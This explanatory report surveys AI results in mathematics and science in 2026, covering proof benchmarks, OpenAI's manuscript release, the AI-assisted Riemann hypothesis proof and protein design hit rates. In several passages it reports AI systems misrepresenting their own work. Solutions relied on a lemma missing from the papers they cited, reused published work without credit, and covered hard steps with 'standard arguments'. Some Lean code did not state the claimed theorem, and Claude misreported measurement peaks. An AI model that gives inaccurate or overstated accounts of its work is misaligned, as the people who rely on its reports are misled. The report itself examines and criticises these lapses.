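For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. They accepted only code that called public models, gave it ten new problems and allowed 24 hours without human help. Thirty specialists then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A proof with a gap could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that the fix would not need review.

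Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The time people had needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether a system would solve it. A problem about random differential equations took its three authors four to five weeks, and one system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. A problem in metric geometry took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it.

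The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one solution relied on, and the papers that solution cited did not seem to contain the lemma. Another solution tried to prove that the answer to a question was no when it was yes. The solutions often worked through routine steps in great detail but said only that the hardest step followed from "standard arguments".

First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on 14 October. This time a wrong answer lost points, so a system that could detect that its answer was wrong did better to submit nothing. Two entrants had also taken part in the second round. One was OpenAI's newest public model on its own, and the other was ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

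| System | Solved in June | Cost | Solved in October | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model (GPT-5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 | about $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

Every October problem was solved correctly by at least one of the five systems, if one ignores poor writing and citations. Only one entrant, a system built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, made major errors in all of its submissions.

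Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. A system that solves 60% of such problems would solve five or fewer out of ten about 37% of the time and seven or more about 38% of the time, so chance alone could explain a rise from five to seven. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall in cost.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) introduced a test made up of problems nobody had solved, whereas First Proof's organisers knew the answers to their questions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open there. He chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. One is that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is a sum of three different fractions with numerator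 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of work. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Two successes against none is weak evidence by itself. If Astra and one rival were equally good and had two successes between them, Astra would have both about a quarter of the time. But Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at these two conjectures, at a cost of at most $271 each. The other four models failed at both, which would be very unlikely if they were as reliable as Astra on these problems.

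Astra resolved five problems across all attempts, at a total cost of over $220,000. This count is separate from the official score because many of those attempts had larger budgets or different settings. The official score also depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost up to $572. Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but the researchers left it out of the score.

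At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, one resolution costs about $10,000 on average. The Lean requirement probably makes the score underestimate what the models can prove, because a model may find a correct argument but exhaust its budget translating it into Lean. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős conjecture with a proof that took 18 pages in prose. The Lean version Epoch AI describes ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

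Published solutions may also leak into the training text of later models. This had not happened by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page. No model Epoch had tested was trained on text from after June 2026, and nobody had solved any of the 68 conjectures by then. Later comparisons can leave out conjectures whose solutions appeared before a model's training ended.

### Hidden answers and open questions

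Epoch AI describes the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 as research-level too, but the people who wrote them know the answers and keep them private. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can mark it. The AI co-mathematician's score of 48% was a record earlier in 2026, but later that year the best systems solved nearly all of Tier 4, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

The gap between near-perfect scores on Tier 4 and 3% on Bloom's list is not entirely due to whether the answers were already known. A model can sometimes get a number right by working out small cases and guessing the pattern, whereas Bloom's conjectures require a complete proof. First Proof helps separate these effects because it required proofs for problems whose answers were known but hidden. Astra solved seven of the ten October problems in a run that cost $36 in total, so having to write a proof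 can't explain most of the drop. The remaining explanations are the added difficulty of writing proofs in Lean and the difficulty of the problems themselves. First Proof's problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, while the shortest proof of an open conjecture might be far longer.

Somebody has already solved each problem with a hidden answer, so a high score on these problems shows that a system can reach solutions within the range of existing experts. Nobody is known to have solved an open problem, so if many experts have tried, a success shows that the system found something they missed, although it may have done so by combining familiar techniques.

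But many open problems have had little attention. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He therefore chose the problems on his list by interest and difficulty.

Failures are also harder to interpret on open problems. A perfect system would score 100% on Tier 4, but nobody knows the highest possible score on Bloom's list, because Lean's axioms may not settle some of the conjectures. Each problem in another Epoch collection requires an object, such as a graph, that a program can check. Epoch estimates that 10–40% of these problems have no solution of the required kind.

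### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom, whose website lists the problems, corrected them. He had marked a problem "open" if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he had missed. The researchers withdrew the claim.

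Finding those papers was still useful, and Tao considered this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. GPT-5 found answers that were hard to find, but this is not evidence that it could have proved the results itself.

In later cases, the systems did more than look up an answer, but a reader who doesn't know the earlier papers will overestimate how much they found for themselves. In First Proof's second round, three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem. Two of them reused his labels without citing his paper. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones drew on recent papers without proper credit, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade.

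### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most announcements don't include the number of problems attempted, but for this one International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough.

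Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, which isn't a solve rate because one family may cover several problems and some manuscripts claim only partial progress. OpenAI may also have left out correct solutions that it considered minor. The stated average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, is per result and may not include failed attempts.

It is also unclear where the 4,000 problems came from. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they suspected the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's query about this. If the mathematicians are right, the list may favour questions that suited the model. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has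 asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would let others judge how hard the whole list was.

About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, but Buzzard found that the code for some of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. People have to check the rest by reading them. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

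Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because one day is not enough to read hundreds of research papers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain possibly serious errors. Reading them is slow, and one mathematician wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

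OpenAI had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the panel recommended that OpenAI release results promptly through traditional academic channels and give the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub and published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used. It did not name the model or release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until others can run the model.

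Bloom's list, which he finalized in August, offers a partial check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of problems. Epoch AI, which links to the Lean proofs, credits the release with many of the 17 solutions known by 29 October. The count shows that the release includes solutions to problems an independent expert had singled out as difficult, but not how many attempts OpenAI's model made at them or what the failed attempts cost.

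## Long-standing problems solved in 2026

Lists like Bloom's measure how often AI systems succeed, but most people heard about AI mathematics in 2026 through a few famous problems. These had gone unsolved for different reasons. The answer to one was a formula that is quick to check but nobody had found. Another had a short proof that experts had missed for decades. The Riemann hypothesis seems to have needed a great deal of modern number theory at once.

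### A formula that refutes the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a short list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, computing each entry by addition and multiplication. One example is F(x, y) = (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, G(u, v) = (u − v², v), undoes it.

The Jacobian determinant, computed from a map's derivatives, shows whether the map has an inverse near a given point. For F it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0, which is 1 everywhere. The map G(x, y) = (x², y) has no inverse, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0). Its determinant is 2x, which varies from point to point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

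A map that has a constant determinant, as F does, and sends two inputs to the same output, as G does, would refute the conjecture. Ordinary algebra software can check such a map exactly in two calculations. It computes the determinant to confirm that every term containing a variable cancels, then evaluates the map at the two inputs to confirm that the outputs are equal.

On a Sunday in July 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample on X. Anthropic's top model had found it that day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The only human contribution Alpöge mentioned was a friend's question about the conjecture.

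Andrew Blumberg, one of First Proof's organisers, called this a significant achievement but said that a counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He said that there are a lot of polynomials, and that checking them all is hard for people but not for machines.

No machine can check every candidate, though. There are about 10⁵⁰ even among maps made of three polynomials in three variables, with no term above degree four and every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1. Mathematicians also had computers for most of the time the conjecture was open, so the model must have had a good way of choosing what to try. Blumberg is right that the problem suits a machine unusually well, since checking is fast and exact and one counterexample is enough. Success here is little evidence of how well AI would do on problems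 that need a proof covering infinitely many cases.

### A short proof that people had missed

A tetrahedron has six edges and four triangular faces. Each edge borders two faces, so walking once around every face covers each edge exactly twice. The same method works for other networks drawn without crossings, but many networks have no faces to walk around. The cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians posed independently in the 1970s, is that every network has a set of closed loops that together cover each edge exactly twice, unless a single edge is the only link between two parts of the network.

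In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the conjecture in just under an hour, using 64 agents in parallel. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes the prompt, which was the main human contribution. The prompt instructed the model to assume that a complete proof exists and not to consider giving up for at least eight hours. It ruled out partial results, summaries of earlier research and the answer that the conjecture is open. Most agents weren't told which approach looked most promising, which kept their attempts from converging too early. Other agents checked each candidate proof against a list of typical errors.

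Bloom called the result "a very nice proof" that was short, elementary and within reach of mathematicians in the 1980s. He thinks they missed it because the key step contains a small, counterintuitive twist. Someone might try the natural way of labelling the network, find that the algebra fails, and conclude that the conjecture can't be that easy, whereas an AI system keeps trying small variations.

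The core ideas of the model's strategy go back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't mention. Bloom assumes that the earlier work influenced the proof. His assessment was the most detailed one public in July, when mathematicians had not yet fully checked the proof.

Bloom expected AI systems to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief". But he thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones they were. By the end of October, a quarter of the hard conjectures on his list had solutions. Either more open problems can be solved this way than he thought, or the newer systems can do more than patiently apply known theory.

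### A geometry problem that needed tools from elsewhere

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. We can fix that distance as 1, because resizing the arrangement doesn't change the count.

A square grid can produce surprisingly many unit distances. A point well inside the grid has only four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight neighbours. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 therefore quadruples the number of unit distances, except near the edges. Similarly, 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, so a point has 32 neighbours at distance √1,105. The geometric problem is thus connected to a question in number theory, namely how many ways an integer can be written as a sum of two squares.

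In a grid of n points, the number of neighbours per point at the best choice of distance grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points can do fundamentally better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

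Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes the result as a counterexample, but it is harder to check than the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Erdős's claim is about growth, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. Disproving it requires a proof that there are ever-larger arrangements in which the number of neighbours per point exceeds some fixed power of n, the number of points. The proof was difficult because it had to combine tools from distant fields.

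Bloom accepts the result and groups it with the cycle double cover conjecture. He writes that both were major problems that turned out to be much easier than people expected, and that neither needed a big new theory. Mathematicians could conceivably have found both proofs decades ago.

### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for real numbers s greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

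These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, the integral of 1/ln t, is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x is below √x × ln x / (8π) once x reaches 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

An earlier attempt by a research version of Claude, which Anthropic described in August, failed to settle the hypothesis but produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American commented in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to being settled than it had been a week earlier.

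The successful attempt took about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result in OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the same release contained two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the line of numbers with real part 1. Another company's model had therefore just made progress on a related problem.

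Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for a simpler system in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method was to count the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting each zero as many times as it is repeated, so if it vanishes five times over at every point in a set, that set has at most 20 points. One shows that a polynomial vanishes repeatedly at a point by differentiating it, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number in the same way.

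Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, and that he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. The substitute for repeated zeros was a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so the chain for primes up to a million would have a thousand links. In a footnote, Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reports.

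Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so it is unclear exactly what he and Claude each contributed. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" (New York Times, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*). Almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt, whereas Alpöge had prepared for this problem since childhood and worked through many rounds with Claude. His success is therefore much stronger evidence about what an expert can find with Claude than about what Claude would find alone.

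### Checking and shortening 17 million lines

On 21 November, the day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. Mint (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

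The code filled 175,187 files, only one of which contained comments. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that a powerful cloud server took 21 hours to compile it. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked.

Its length is therefore a poor guide to how hard the proof was to find. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Anthropic said in September that Claude had translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and that the translation ran to 13 million lines. That code was nearly as long, even though nobody had to discover the argument.

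The volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann proof by deleting code that the final theorem doesn't use. This removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions that Claude had written under their direction. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant for reading, and the other has about 76,000. Sernau says they expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the boundaries between files, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

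This shows how useful a sound proof checker is once someone has a first solution. Claude could try a shortcut anywhere in the proof and use Lean to check whether the proof still worked. Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and his tools found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Understanding has come more slowly. Alpöge first said that his attempts to get a readable proof out of Claude ran to over 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke. The more serious write-ups are still very long. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions one of 1,687 pages and another, by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, of 1,155. AI systems did much of the work on both, and nobody has yet independently reviewed either in full.

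Rubinstein's account is shorter, but the 265-page version of 22 November still lacked proofs of several intermediate results. It explains the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For instance, zero is the only multiple of 2²⁰ between −1,048,576 and 1,048,576, so if a multiple of 2²⁰ can be shown to lie between those values, it must be zero. Divisibility seems to play the role that repeated zeros play in Stepanov's proof, with size in place of degree.

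On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a version of the method for a broader family of zeta functions. An independent check found that the company's Lean code compiles but assumes three outside theorems as axioms. Someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. As of early December, no journal had published a complete readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions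 continue. His hesitation is about the prize and the role of AI, and gives no reason to doubt the Lean proof.

### The disputed Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Institute's problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether, for example, its speed can become infinite after a finite time.

OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after a cryptic post by Alpöge made people there suspect that Anthropic had solved one of the prize problems. It ran a powerful model on several problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing, and announced a week later that its agents had found a flow that breaks down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem for a year, posted related results the same day.

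OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, which the institute's official wording allows in a proof of breakdown. Proving breakdown with no force would be a stronger result, since the wording also allows a force of zero.

Mathematicians have not accepted this proof as fully as the Riemann proof. There is a dispute over whether it answers the original question, and one preprint argues that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't follow the argument in its paper. If so, the code could still prove the theorem it states, but it would not verify the paper's argument. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the BBC reported on 2 December that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in Alpöge's. Some also allege that OpenAI relied on earlier work more than it acknowledged.

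On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that a fluid can break down without any outside force. If their proof is correct, it will settle the problem whether or not OpenAI's version is correct.

### What a single success can refute

A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. Professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In October Terence Tao had suggested that solving the hypothesis would take something beyond current AI and might happen around 2050.

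One correct proof is enough to refute the claim that such a problem is out of reach of people working with current AI. The Riemann hypothesis is especially good evidence because people had long singled it out as a test. As Zvi points out, one could reasonably suspect that the famous problems solved earlier happened to be easy for AI. That explanation is less convincing for a problem named in advance.

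Tao had said in March that mathematicians value problems like this partly because solving them probably requires new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. Rubinstein's account suggests that Alpöge and Claude found new links, but specialists have to understand much more of the proof before they can tell how new its ideas are. An unexpected route to a proof could also mean that the problem was easier than mathematicians had thought.

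These cases don't show how often AI systems succeed, and at least one known attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed, in August. The BBC report cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems, but these don't show what any one solution cost.

### Proofs without understanding

Several mathematicians objected to how Alpöge released his proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, which doesn't explain why the zeros lie on a line.

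Tao had made a broader criticism before the Riemann proof appeared. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he said that more "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the destination. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and an AI system that reaches the solution too soon may deprive people of both.

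In September, a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results. Tao was relieved that she had published before AI solutions "contaminated" the problem, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*.

The weeks after the Riemann proof offer some evidence against him. Having a complete proof let Rubinstein look for its main ideas immediately, and others began extending the method within nine days. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says that understanding the proof could lead to new areas of mathematics and new conjectures. He thinks mathematicians can get a readable version below 10,000 pages, and perhaps below 1,000. But much of this work again depends on AI, and nobody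 can know what ideas people would have had if the problem had stayed open.

Alessandro Masullo's rival attempt gives some idea of what may be lost. Masullo, Conrad's former student, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof of a broader statement, using a completely different approach. He and Conrad had planned another year of work. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, they let Ravi Vakil of Stanford post the unfinished 940-page draft. Page 522 still has a note to state and prove the main theorems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. Conrad considered the argument credible, but within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it that Masullo still has to resolve.

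## Science, where checking a solution takes an experiment

Anyone can recheck a Lean proof on a computer, but in chemistry or biology, someone has to make the proposed molecule or material and measure what it does. Each measurement costs money, takes days or weeks, and may be wrong. A search that relies on millions of quick trials, as AlphaEvolve's does, would be too expensive in a laboratory, so choosing the right candidates to test matters much more.

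### What a test budget buys

Suppose a laboratory has $100,000 and each test costs $200, so it can afford 500 tests. The hit rate is the probability that a candidate works, and it plays the same role here as the solve rate p does for a language model. By the formula for pass@k, the chance of at least one hit in 500 independent tests reaches 95% when p is about 0.6%. Other hit rates require very different budgets:

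| Hit rate | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $599,000 |
| 0.6% | 498 | $99,600 |
| 10% | 29 | $5,800 |
| 25% | 11 | $2,200 |

An AI system that proposes better candidates raises the hit rate, even if it can't predict which ones will work. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 10% cuts the average number of experiments needed for a first hit from about 1,000 to about 10.

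A higher hit rate also makes positive results from any imperfect test more trustworthy. If a test detects every working candidate but wrongly passes 2% of the others, 500 tests at a hit rate of 0.6% give 3 real hits and about 10 false ones. At a hit rate of 25%, they give 125 real hits and 7 or 8 false ones. Repeating the test on the apparent hits removes most of the false ones if the errors are random, but not if something causes the same error each time, such as a protein that sticks to everything.

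### Protein folding

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and most fold into a particular shape that largely determines what they do. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find this shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying 10¹³ of them every second would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second.

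Levinthal concluded that proteins don't search at random. A common explanation today is that partly correct folds tend to have lower energy than wrong ones, so the chain drifts towards its final shape. The energy acts like the graded scores that guide AlphaEvolve.

In 1998 two groups of computer scientists proved that finding a protein's best fold is NP-hard in a simplified model. The model places a chain of two kinds of amino acid, water-avoiding (H) and water-loving (P), on a grid. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that sit side by side without being neighbours in the chain. On a square grid, bending the chain H-P-P-H into a U puts its two ends side by side and gives one such pair, the maximum. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved hardness for a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved it for a square one.

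In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted most of the protein structures in CASP, a contest whose organisers hold back experimental results, with high accuracy. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold 2 learned from the roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over decades. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If the amino acid at position 12 tends to be bigger in species where the one at position 80 is smaller, the two probably touch in the folded protein. Many such clues can determine a shape without a search through 3^100 possibilities.

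AlphaFold's success is compatible with the NP-hardness results, which concern the worst case over all possible chains. Evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, since a cell can't depend on a protein that rarely folds into its working shape. AlphaFold also only has to predict the shape an experiment would show, without proving that this shape has the lowest possible energy, and it may sometimes be wrong. Its success therefore shows that natural proteins have patterns a network can learn, but it isn't evidence about whether P equals NP.

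Prediction gets worse when those clues are missing or a protein has no single shape. Many proteins have few known relatives, and some have long stretches that never settle into a shape. Others switch between two folds. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter found in 2022 that 94% of AlphaFold 2's predictions for such proteins captured one fold but not the other. Antibodies are also difficult, because the parts that bind a target vary so much that evolutionary comparison helps little. AlphaFold 3's developers found that its accuracy on antibodies bound to their targets kept improving as they generated more predictions, up to a thousand, and picked the one the model ranked highest.

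### Hit rates for designed proteins

Protein design reverses the problem by starting with a job and looking for a chain that does it. A common job is to bind, or latch onto, a chosen target protein, as many drugs do.

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which two Claude models each designed 30 small binding proteins per target. People supplied a prompt of about 30,000 tokens and then gave no scientific advice. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran publicly available design programs, and used other programs to discard weak candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs.

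Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets in the laboratory, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one success. The 354 include fairly weak binders. Anthropic calls a binder "high-affinity" only if its dissociation constant is below 10 nanomolar. This constant is the concentration at which half of the target is occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. Claude produced high-affinity binders for at least six targets.

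Two AI systems from 2025, Chai-2 and Germinal, design antibodies. Chai Discovery, the AI company that developed Chai-2, tested up to 20 of its designs on each of 52 targets and counted a design as a hit if a sensor detected binding. Germinal, developed at the Arc Institute, a research organisation, designs nanobodies (small, simple antibodies). Its developers tested 43 to 101 designs on each of four targets. In *Arc Discoveries*, Collison, who co-founded the institute, cites Germinal's best hit rate of 22% and says such rates could reduce screening from thousands of candidates to a few dozen.

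| System | Designs tested | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 30 for each of 13 targets | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 30 for each of 13 targets | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 30 for each of 15 targets | 35.1% |
| Chai-2, antibodies | up to 20 for each of 52 targets | 16% |
| Germinal, nanobodies | 43 to 101 for each of 4 targets | 4% to 22%, depending on the target |

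These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because antibodies are harder to design than small binding proteins and the targets differ. Anthropic's comparison with a typical hit rate of 10–15% in other campaigns has the same weakness. Its result for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, allows a better comparison because entrants in an Adaptyv competition worked on the same target. Mythos Preview had a 40% hit rate, compared with 3.7% for the entrants.

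Average hit rates also hide large differences between targets. Chai-2 found no binder for half of its targets. If every design had a 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would all fail only 3% of the time. Claude's hit rates ranged from 0% to 90%, and none of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed success. That protein is smooth and flexible, which leaves a binder little to hold on to. On TNFα, an important drug target, Opus 4.8 succeeded and the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. So the budgets in the table above can be badly wrong for any particular target.

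The higher hit rates also come with a computing cost. Each session covering all the targets could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $25,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, compared with $78,000 for 390 tests at $200 each. Much of the success is also due to the specialised design programs, since Claude's contribution was to choose among them and combine them.

Anthropic left out one of the original 16 targets because its molecules clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the results impossible to interpret. Repeating a test doesn't fix this kind of error.

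AI may also make checks faster. In the same post, Anthropic describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of one compound. Within 25 minutes, the model estimated the compound's purity at 96.4%; the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because of other work in the queue. Claude initially reported that four peaks had disappeared in a follow-up measurement, then corrected this to two. One routine sample is weak evidence of how often such errors would go unnoticed.

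### New materials that may not have been new

In a November 2023 paper in *Nature*, Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a neural network that predicts which inorganic crystals are stable. It had identified 2.2 million candidate structures, of which about 380,000 seemed stable enough to be good prospects for synthesis. The team reported a hit rate above 80% when the network was given a full structure, compared with about 1% in earlier work. A "hit" was a crystal that was also stable according to a standard quantum-mechanical calculation. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, but most had never been made.

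The second paper came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The lab chose recipes using models trained on published syntheses, mixed and heated powders, and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Software compared the scattering pattern with the one expected for the target. The team reported that it made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, after trying 355 recipes.

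Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had made no new materials. The main problem was disorder. A prediction might put two metals in alternating positions, while in the real crystal they share those positions at random. The two versions have the same overall composition and very similar X-ray patterns, so a careless analyst can mistake one for the other. The team estimated that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

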